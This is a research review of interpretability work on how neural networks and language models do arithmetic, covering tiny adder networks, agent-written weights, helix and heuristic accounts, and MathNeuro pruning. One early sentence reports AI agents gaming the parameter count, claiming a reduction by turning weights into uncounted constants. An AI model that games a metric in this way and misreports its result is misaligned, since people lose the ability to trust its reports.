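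These records depend on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the network uses it in several places, and does not count fixed wave-shaped position codes at all. The period of 11 in Ganesan's network is therefore not counted, although it contains the information about which digits belong together. Ganesan gives the previous record as 6, which is disputed, or 10 under strict counting, which includes constants that act as weights. When Ganesan asked agents to improve on 5, the agents claimed one parameter within minutes by turning four weights into constants in the program code. Under strict counting, the total was still 5.

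### The gap between hand-coded and trained networks

A hand-coded entry proves that a given number of weights can represent addition, and a trained entry also proves that a training method can find such weights from a random start. Zarechnev and Claude compared their trained network of 57 parameters with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 and called the difference the discoverability gap. Compared with Ganesan's network, the gap is now more than elevenfold.

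The gap partly reflects how much effort has gone into each category. Early contestants found that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, which looked like a limit of training. Other designs later trained successfully with 311 parameters and then with 57. Many of the reductions came from restricting the design so that training had less to find. In the 57-parameter network, for example, three numbers determine the vectors of all ten digits, and a fixed position code marks matching columns. Training still had to find the attention weights that use this code and the weights that detect carries.

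The choice of training examples mattered too. In one setup, a moderate share of the examples were sums with many carries, and the training program stopped using them once accuracy was high. Only about one in ten random starts led to a working 75-parameter network. When the share was much larger and was phased out on a fixed schedule, all three random starts led to a working 74-parameter network. So training often failed to find good weights even though the network could represent them, and better examples largely solved this.

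Zarechnev and Claude also used the trained weights to guide the design of the next, smaller version. The 74-parameter network had a row of near-zero weights in the matrix it used for queries and keys, so they removed that row. In the final network, the digits 0 to 9 lie on an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart. A version with one MLP neuron got only 60% of tokens right, which fits the formula above, where detecting a carry takes two neurons.

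A single matrix could do the jobs of two matrices in an earlier version of the network, even though their weights were so different that this seemed impossible. When the network was forced to share one matrix, training found another solution that worked equally well. It is also not entirely clear how the final network handles carries, because the paper describes it as both looking ahead at the digits of the question and passing carries along through the answer.

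Training can also produce weights that follow place value. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, trained a network with a convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions using fixed weights. The trained weights were similar for both numbers being added and grew roughly in the ratio 1:10:100 across columns. This is direct evidence, though Liu concedes that the design may be too closely fitted to the task.

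### Weights written by AI agents

AI agents can now write such weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents a small transformer and told them to set its weights in code, without training or fitting. After each attempt, the agent saw the network's accuracy on 200 examples, and it could revise the network for 30 to 50 rounds. The 13 algorithmic tasks included five-digit addition and multiplication, sorting, and finding the greatest common divisor.

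Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each task twice, and all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy, including on 2,000 examples the agent had not seen. Most of the effort went into shrinking the networks. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Claude Haiku 5.5. To detect hidden fitting, the researchers altered the data and reran the code that wrote the weights. The weights stayed the same in all 1,303 Opus networks they could check this way.

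The agents mostly translated known algorithms into weights. The smallest multiplication network has two attention layers and no MLP. For 12 × 34, its first layer would compute 4 × 12 = 48 and 3 × 12 = 36, and its second would weight these by place value and add them to get 360 + 48 = 408. To write the answer, the network finds how many hundreds fit into 408, subtracts the 400 it has written, and continues with the remaining 8. It never computes a carry, but it needs 64-bit precision, like the whole-number design for addition. One wrong digit also makes all the following ones wrong.

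Mehta and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the networks. Opus described each one in at most 200 words, and new sessions rebuilt it from the description alone. All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks scored 100%, but this is weak evidence that the descriptions were good, because networks that other sessions wrote without any description also scored 100%. The sizes are more informative, since networks built from a description had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the original, while those built without one had about 2,000 times as many.

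The method builds on *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab. They printed the weights of small networks, mostly game-playing ones, as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the networks did, how to repair them, and how to write new ones. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the main experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, set the grading rules in advance, and added untrained networks as a control.

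Much of the work on writing and repairing weights replicated. Claude edited a network that had never got a simulated car up a hill, and the new version succeeded in all 1,024 trials. The repaired control networks, and the ones Claude wrote without feedback, all followed textbook methods. Claude was less reliable at reading weights. It recognised all ten untrained networks, but when Kundu asked which language each of three text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of the models was trained on English. So an agent that can write weights for addition may still be unable to work out an unfamiliar algorithm from trained weights.

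### Carries in networks that learned from examples

Most research on how trained networks handle carries has studied their activations. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and write the highest digit of the answer first. Training used 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. The model's three attention heads attended to three neighbouring columns, and for most answer digits each head had its own task. The third head supplied the sum of the digits in the answer digit's own column, without the carry. The second determined whether the next column to the right produced a carry or added up to 9, and the first checked for a carry one column further right.

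This explains why the network did well on sums like 45 + 55 and badly on sums like 445 + 555. In 45 + 55, the hundreds digit depends on the tens column, which adds up to 9, and on the units column, which produces a carry. The three heads cover both columns. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on the hundreds and tens columns, which each add up to 9, and on the units column, which is too far away for the heads to cover.

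The evidence for the heads' tasks comes from attention patterns, training curves and ablations of activations. Replacing the third head's output with its average raised the error on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez also proposed that the MLP stores a table of the 60 possible combinations of the heads' results, but they neither tested this nor read it from the MLP's weights. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues found the same three-column limit in their own one-layer network, also from attention patterns.

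Training can overcome this limit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that 29 of 46 small models trained on data with extra difficult cases exceeded 99.99% accuracy, on numbers of up to 13 digits. The accurate models all used the same algorithm but assigned its steps to different heads. They work from left to right and gradually determine which columns receive a carry. A column total of 10 or more always produces a carry and a total of 8 or less never does, so the model needs to check the lower columns only when the total is 9. The researchers confirmed this algorithm by activation patching on four worked examples, so this finding too comes from activations.

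Multiplication has larger carries. In 99 × 99, the units column gives 81, which leaves a 1 and carries 8. The tens column then totals 81 + 81 + 8 = 170 and carries 17. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The only network trained without spaces between digits got 1% of the products right. Three networks trained with a space token between digits got 89%, 80% and 78% right. The researchers suspect that the spaces help because the model can prepare the next digit there without also having to represent the current one, but they did not test this explanation.

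In the successful networks, the activations at the space before each answer digit lay on a ring, and the angle corresponded to the incoming carry. To test whether the model used this angle, Satariyan and colleagues patched in the activation from another multiplication with the same column total but a different carry. Patching after the fifth of the six layers changed one of the middle digits to match the new carry in 84% of cases. Because the column totals matched, the activation might hold either the carry alone or the column total with the carry added. The remaining errors in the middle digits were nearly always off by one, as one would expect if the angle were slightly wrong.

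Only one result in this study comes directly from weights. In the embedding matrix, the vectors of the digits 0 to 9 formed a circle in order of value, much like the circles in modular addition. The experiments located the carry in the activations, but not the attention heads that move it between positions or the weights that compute it.

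## Do large models add by one algorithm or by many rules of thumb?

A pretrained language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about the method it learns. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as small networks trained only on modular addition use circles. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models use many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. In their account, many neurons each recognise a simple pattern in the numbers and favour the answers that fit it.

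Both studies used addition problems in which every number, including the answer, is a single token. Llama-3, for example, has one token for each number from 0 to 999. The model must therefore produce the whole answer in one step, at the position of the equals sign, and cannot work column by column as it writes.

### The route through the model

Both accounts build on a 2023 study by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Memory or Reasoning?* In the models Stolfo and colleagues examined, early MLP blocks process the numbers and the operator, attention heads in the middle layers carry this information to the last token, and later MLP blocks at that token work out the result. The study showed where the computation happens but not how the MLP blocks perform it.

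Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the same route in GPT-NeoX-20B by early decoding. This method multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had to answer at that point. On 500 additions with numbers up to 520, the right answer became a leading candidate only around layers 35 to 40 of 44, though on sums below 100 it appeared as early as layer 26. Each of the two addends became the top candidate after some attention block in just under half of the prompts, but never after an MLP block. This fits the idea that attention moves the numbers and the MLP blocks combine them.

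In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers appeared in this way. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats one number as the input to a function that gradually changes the other. But early decoding can detect only what the unembedding matrix can read, and models also store numbers in other directions. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found 13 such directions in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers digit by digit. When they replaced the number stored there with another that had the same first digit, the model still wrote that digit, but in 77.6% of cases its next digit came from the replacement. GPT-NeoX may store its seemingly missing number in a similar way.

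Li and colleagues extended the circuit work to expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For some types of expression, the intermediate result (here 4) became readable at the last token, then faded in later layers as the final result (7) appeared. The model can thus do two steps of arithmetic in successive layers without writing out the intermediate result. It also used different attention heads for expressions with different operators.

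### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers ran GPT-J on single numbers, applied a Fourier transform to its activations after the first layer, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also had a part that grew roughly in a straight line with the number. They combined these into one formula for the activation of a number a:

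$$h(a)=C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]\quad\text{with } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

The bracket contains nine numbers, one for the line and two for each of the four periods. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, and here four circles share the line. The matrix C comes from fitting the formula to activations and is not one of the model's weights.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on every circle. For 36 + 47:

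| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 47 | Sum of the angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 169.2° | 298.8° |

The last column contains the angles of 83. The circle with period 10 gives its last digit, the circle with period 100 gives its rough position among the numbers below 100, and the straight line separates it from 183.

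To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a different first number, then patched in the activation for the correct number. At the best layer, the real activation raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. The value from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, nine principal components of the activations by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix formula did less well on other tasks, raising the score less than the principal components did for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

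In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total contribution. Most of these 20 moved the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then produced a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turned it into scores for the answers.

The input weights of the important MLP neurons read a value from the residual stream that rises and falls in waves as the two numbers change. When the researchers set all but about 1% of the neurons to their average values, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of the remaining neurons with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of that performance. The researchers also multiplied the neurons' output weights by the unembedding matrix and found that many neurons raised the scores of answers at regular intervals, often with the same period as the wave they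 read.

This evidence does not show the rotation itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identity behind the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that step. In small networks, the same circles were also compatible with the pizza algorithm, so finding a helix for the sum does not establish how the model computed it. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the helix for the sum restored less of the model's behaviour. The researchers suspect that Llama's gated MLP blocks allow it to use other methods.

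They also suggest why a model might use circles instead of a simple number line. The best line through GPT-J's number activations fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), yet adding positions along it gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. A small error on the line can turn 83 into 84, but these numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

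### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic arithmetic operations. They first used activation patching to find the circuit, a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks. When they set everything outside the circuit to average values, Llama-3 8B kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer. They then found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough in the MLP blocks in the second half of the model. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

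Their reading of a neuron combines the prompts that activate it with its output weights, the vector v that it writes to the residual stream. Multiplying v by $u_c$, the unembedding matrix's vector for an answer c, gives

$$\text{effect on the score of } c=\text{activation}\times(v\cdot u_c)$$

The products $v\cdot u_c$ are the same for every prompt, so they show which answers the neuron promotes or suppresses whenever it is active.

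In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one of the active neurons in Llama-3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Suppose that a second neuron responds to results ending in 8, and that the residual stream has only two dimensions. If the range neuron has output weights (1, 0) and an activation of 3, and the last-digit neuron has output weights (0, 1) and an activation of 2, made-up unembedding vectors give these scores:

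| Answer | Unembedding vector | Range neuron | Last-digit neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | (2, 2) | +6 | +4 | 10 |
| 165 | (2, −1) | +6 | −2 | 4 |
| 48 | (−1, 2) | −3 | +4 | 1 |
| 305 | (−1, −1) | −3 | −2 | −5 |

Each neuron promotes several answers, and 158 is the only one that both promote. In the real model, many more neurons each promote the right answer a little.

The multiplication shows only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons responding to just one of the two numbers often write information for later layers to use. The list of answers these neurons promote may therefore reveal little about their role.

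The researchers then defined several kinds of rule, such as "the result lies in this range", "the first number is even" or "the two numbers are equal". A program compared the prompts on which each neuron was most active with the prompts that each rule covers. For neurons that promote answers directly, it also considered the output weights. It counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was more than 60%. Of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation, 91% followed at least one rule.

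Ablations support these labels. Setting all the neurons of one rule to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The drop was partial because each prompt activates several kinds of neuron. In another experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove for each prompt based only on the rules it satisfies. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

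They repeated this experiment on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved earlier in training. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version they tested, starting with the first one that was good at arithmetic. So they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

This account also predicts mistakes, because the rules are imperfect. A neuron for even numbers may respond to most of them but not to 226. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. The study's main weakness is that people chose the rules. As the researchers acknowledge, a neuron can match a category that makes sense to people even if the model's computation divides up differently.

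### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. For 36 + 47, if the first path put the answer between 78 and 87 and the second gave a last digit of 3, the answer could only be 83. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes the two paths as separate coarse and fine processing.

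Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found a similar division in 2024, in a version of GPT-2 XL trained further on addition. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, the model's MLP blocks mainly handled magnitude, while its attention blocks mainly handled the periodic parts of the number. This division is consistent with both the helix and the heuristics accounts. In the helix account, the line and the slow waves give the size, and the faster waves give the last digit. In the heuristics account, range neurons give the size and last-digit neurons give the last digit.

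### Adding months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions are a good test of whether a model uses the circles found in its activations. Language models represent the twelve months on a circle, so a model could find the month six months after August by moving halfway around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February.

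They located this step with distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions in the residual stream until swapping the activations along them between two prompts changes the answer in the intended way. Swapping the month in the question worked almost perfectly just before the MLP block in layer 18, but the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it, where they could swap the answer instead. This block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Cheng and colleagues had found a peak effect on the result at the same layer of Llama-3 8B, a closely related model.

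Feucht and colleagues then moved activations between the two kinds of question. When they patched activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14. Across such patches, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Patching from ordinary sums into calendar questions produced the expected month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. The model had often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. In 63% of the interventions on failed month questions, patching produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

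To find the neurons responsible, the researchers turned to the weights. They calculated how much of each neuron's output vector d lies within the directions R that hold the answer:

$$\omega=\frac{\lVert R^{\top}d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

For ordinary addition, only 28 neurons in layer 18 (0.2%) scored above 0.4. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the remaining neurons in that MLP block to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%. Almost all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28.

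These neurons form groups whose responses repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as the sum increases. Each group's output weights point towards the circle with the same period. Feucht and colleagues call this base-10 addition because of the periods, although it doesn't involve writing digits and carrying between columns. They had to estimate the circles from activations, but the match between the activations and the weights shows how particular weights use the circles.

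*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method, using a transcoder, which is a substitute for an MLP block trained to produce the same outputs with only a few units active at a time. Removing the 87 addition units found in the transcoder lowered accuracy to 30.6%, compared with 23.6% after removing the 28 original neurons. The units most similar to those neurons also had responses that correlated strongly with the neurons' responses.

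### Symbols, words and code

If a model adds with a general mechanism, it should use the same neurons whether a problem is written as "3 + 5", a story about apples or a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues tested this in three Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found the most overlap among the top 50 to 100 per layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they set all but about 100 to 500 shared neurons in each late MLP layer to average values, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. The model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction.

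Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved when they were written as code or as a story but got wrong when they were written in symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. They conclude that most failures come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. But both versions of a problem have the same correct answer, so the copied activations may simply have carried that answer over. The experiment shows that these neurons can carry the answer in either format, but it is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the failed run.

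The neurons' roles were also less stable than their locations. Among the shared addition neurons, 53.9% received exactly the same rule labels in all three formats. The average across the four operations was 30.6%.

### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from two ways of describing the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 3 a heuristic. Its response repeats every ten numbers, so it is also a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to addition neurons in Llama-3 8B suggest that neurons fitting both descriptions are common. The most frequent labels were digit patterns in the result (808 neurons) and remainders of the result (596), both of which can be periodic. Ranges of the result came third (387), which resemble the slow waves and the line.

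Feucht and colleagues tested the connection most directly. Two of their 28 neurons have a period of 2. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Each implements a simple rule of thumb, and both write to the same circle. Removing these two neurons moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. At least in this block, individual neurons look like heuristics but together carry out a periodic computation.

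Their experiments cover one MLP block in one model, whereas Nikankin and colleagues identified thousands of neurons across 16 layers. It is unknown how many of those neurons belong to periodic groups. The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete, because without the rest of the block the model failed mainly on sums of two large numbers, which may need neurons with longer periods. To change the answer by moving activations around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their usual size.

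Researchers also only partly understand how the neurons combine two numbers. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input with their gate weights and the other with their up weights. The MLP block then multiplies the two results, as a rotation requires. But in ordinary addition, all 28 read both numbers with both sets of weights. Nobody has yet derived the sum from these weights, as Yip and colleagues did for a small network.

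GPT-J's mistakes are compatible with both explanations, although an exact algorithm should not make any. When the model gave a wrong number, it was exactly ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no link between these errors and carrying, but they did find that the model's scores peak at every tenth number, so answers ten away from the right one also score highly. Weak range heuristics would produce the same errors. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies comparisons instead of sums, notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

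A periodic peak in a model's weights is poor evidence that the model has learned usable arithmetic structure, which makes the periodic account harder to generalise. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a Fourier transform to the number vectors in many models' embedding matrices and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data. Yet a simple classifier could usually recover a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings, and could not from the LSTM's. This objection doesn't apply to Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, because they also patched the helix into the model.

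Even a shape that affects the answer may come from the model's representation of another quantity. In 23 × 17, for instance, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle that seems to represent the last digit may come from the model's representation of 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, removed such related quantities from the activations of the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. By their criterion, 81% of the shapes they tested were inherited from a related quantity. Changing these shapes affected the answer about as often as changing the others. Wherever the evidence for one shape was strong, that shape was a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number. This refines the helix account without contradicting it.

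The importance of Fourier waves also differs between models. Juan and colleagues trained sets of directions that control the answer and picked out the 11 most closely aligned with Fourier waves. These 11 recovered about 84% of the full set's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 23% in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, which is a different task from producing 83 as one token, but the study does not show that this causes the difference.

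Models that add digit by digit also have to deal with carries. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which writes the highest digit first. In a shorter example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, these columns are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. The model's final activations changed smoothly with this value instead of jumping from one whole carry to the next. Its errors were concentrated where the value was close to a whole number, because a small inaccuracy there could make the carry one too high or too low.

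## Can the weights that matter for mathematics be singled out?

Solving a word problem takes more than addition, so the neurons that add two numbers can only be part of what a model uses. Some researchers therefore make no assumption about the computation. They score every weight by how much it seems to matter for mathematical text, then change the high-scoring weights to see what the model loses or gains. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, called MathNeuro.

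### How MathNeuro scores a weight

The score comes from Wanda, a method for making models smaller. A weight multiplies its input, so a small weight with a large input can affect the result more than a large weight with a small input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore scored each weight by its absolute size times the norm of its input:

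$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input j to output i, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all tokens. Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Wanda, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. When they chose the weights by size alone, accuracy fell to 46.9%. In the 65-billion-parameter version, Wanda lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model can do without a weight.

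MathNeuro uses the other end of the ranking and compares two kinds of text:

1. Run the model on a number of mathematical samples and add up each weight's scores.
2. Do the same with general-language samples.
3. In each layer, find the K% of weights with the highest totals for mathematics, and the K% with the highest totals for general language.
4. Keep the weights that are in the mathematics group but not in the general-language group.

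Suppose that a neuron has two incoming weights, 0.9 and −0.2, and that K is 50%, so one of the two makes the cut for each task:

| Weight | Input norm, mathematics | Score, mathematics | Input norm, general | Score, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.6 |

The weight −0.2 ranks highest for mathematics, and 0.9 ranks highest for general language. MathNeuro therefore labels −0.2 as mathematical, although it is much smaller in magnitude than 0.9.

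A weight's size is the same for both tasks, so it cancels out of the ratio between its two scores. For −0.2 this ratio is 10/3, and any other weight that reads the same input has the same ratio, whatever its size. All the difference between the tasks comes from how active the input is in each. The size still affects whether a weight makes the cut. If $a$ stands for the input's total norm on a task and $t$ for the lowest score that makes the cut, MathNeuro selects a weight when

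$$\frac{t_{\text{math}}}{a_{\text{math}}}\;\le\;|W|\;<\;\frac{t_{\text{general}}}{a_{\text{general}}}$$

If the second weight were −0.7 instead of −0.2, its scores would be 7.0 and 2.1. It would then rank at the top for both tasks, so it would no longer count as mathematical, even though its input had not changed.

The score doesn't account for the weight's sign or what later layers do with the result. Sun and colleagues compare Wanda to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from the 1980s that estimated how removing a weight would affect the whole network's error. Wanda estimates only the effect on the output of the weight's own neuron. An input that merely responds to digits or dollar signs could give its weights high mathematical scores, so the ranking can't show that a model needs these weights to reason without experiments that change them.

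### Removing the selected weights

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, and Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion. They took the mathematical samples from GSM8K and the general samples from either RACE, a reading comprehension test, or MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Most experiments used 500 samples from each dataset, but some used only one sample from each. They set the selected weights to zero and tested the model on 200 GSM8K problems and on RACE and MMLU. They ran each experiment five times with different samples.

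MathNeuro was compared with three other ways of choosing weights. The first used Wanda's score without the filter for general language, and the second picked the same number of weights at random. The third was LAPE, a method from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) for finding neurons that specialise in one human language. LAPE measures how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each kind of text, then calculates the entropy of these rates, which is low if the neuron is active mainly in one or two kinds. For example, a neuron active on 40% of tokens in GSM8K and 2% in each of RACE and MMLU has an entropy of 0.37, while equal rates would give 1.10.

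Removing the weights MathNeuro selected destroyed the models' performance on GSM8K but reduced performance on RACE and MMLU about as much as removing random weights did. Removing the unfiltered Wanda selection destroyed performance on GSM8K and the other tasks too. In Llama 1B, removing even the top 0.01% was enough to eliminate mathematical ability. Sun and colleagues describe a possible reason the unfiltered selection did wider damage. In models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few features have values about 100 times larger than usual, and setting them to zero badly damages the model. Weights that take these features as input would score highly on any text, so MathNeuro's filter would exclude them. But most of the models in this experiment are smaller, so this can't be the whole explanation.

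LAPE's results varied a lot between models and samples, perhaps partly because of its thresholds. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the method depends heavily on them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the original version as keeping only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

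Even with a single sample of each kind, MathNeuro found weights whose removal destroyed GSM8K performance. Removing them damaged other tasks more than removing the weights it found with 500 samples of each.

The choice of K is a weak point in the design. Christ and colleagues tried eight values from 0.01% to 15% and reported the best one for each model, which was 15% for Llama 1B and 1% for Llama 8B. Choosing K after seeing the results can make a method look more precise than it is. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, repeated the experiment on these two models and Qwen3 4B, and published the results for every K. At all values from 1% to 15%, each model lost at least 89% of its original score on English GSM8K. Within this range, the effect on mathematics therefore doesn't depend on picking a particular K, but the damage to other abilities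 does. Llama 1B lost 12% of its MMLU score at K = 1% and more than a quarter at K = 5%.

Shomali and colleagues also removed mathematics, physics and other quantitative subjects from MMLU. With those subjects included, weights that matter for mathematics could score highly as "general" weights, and MathNeuro would filter them out. These are the English results at K = 1%, with the reduced MMLU as the general task:

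| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.0% | 2.5% | 45.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.5% | 2.5% | 71.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 0.7% | 67.9% | 62.4% |

Llama 1B's MMLU loss is the most serious, although all three models lost a similar number of points. The questions have four options, so a model can get 25% by guessing. Llama 1B started only 20.8 points above that level and lost 5.6 of them, or 27%. By the same measure, Qwen3 4B lost about 10% and Llama 8B about 13%. The separation between mathematics and other knowledge is therefore clearer in the two larger models.

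Two control tasks is also a small sample. Christ and colleagues added five more general tests and three mathematical ones, and again the pruned models mostly kept their general abilities and lost their mathematical ones. One of the general tests is uninformative because its scores stayed the same whichever weights the researchers removed. They suspect the models were guessing on it all along.

### Lost mathematics or lost format

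A GSM8K answer takes several written steps, while most of the control tasks only require the model to pick an option. A model that could no longer write a long answer would fail GSM8K and still do well on the controls.

One example from Christ and colleagues looks like this kind of failure. Betty is saving for a $100 wallet, and Llama 1B originally worked out correctly how much more she needs. After pruning, it repeated that her grandparents had given her $15 until the answer ended. But the pruned model still wrote a coherent explanation of several sentences when it answered an MMLU question about a medical diagnosis. The pruned models also did worse on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. Both results suggest that pruning removed more than the ability to write long answers, although the researchers show only a few full answers.

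Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, counted such loops in versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They deleted whole MLP neurons instead of single weights. They scored each neuron by how much higher its average activation was on GSM8K than on general questions and conversations, divided by the standard deviation. When they deleted the 10% of neurons with the highest scores, GSM8K accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the models often produced loops or nonsense. Answers to general prompts stayed fairly similar to those of the original models, but the researchers measured only similarity, so it is unclear how many were still correct.

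They also did the reverse and deleted the least mathematical neurons. After losing 30% of its neurons, the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in a loop or failed to stop, mostly after the model had given a complete answer. Pruning can therefore break a model's ability to stop while leaving much of its mathematics intact. Further training on GSM8K reduced the loops and restored some accuracy, raising the same model's score from 57.9% to 73.8% when 35% of its neurons were gone.

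Scores also depend on how a program finds the answer in the model's output. Shomali and colleagues scored GSM8K with a strict program, which looks for a phrase like "The answer is 18", and a flexible one, which looks for a number in the text. In German, the unmodified Qwen3 4B scored 68.5% with the strict program and only 40.0% with the flexible one.

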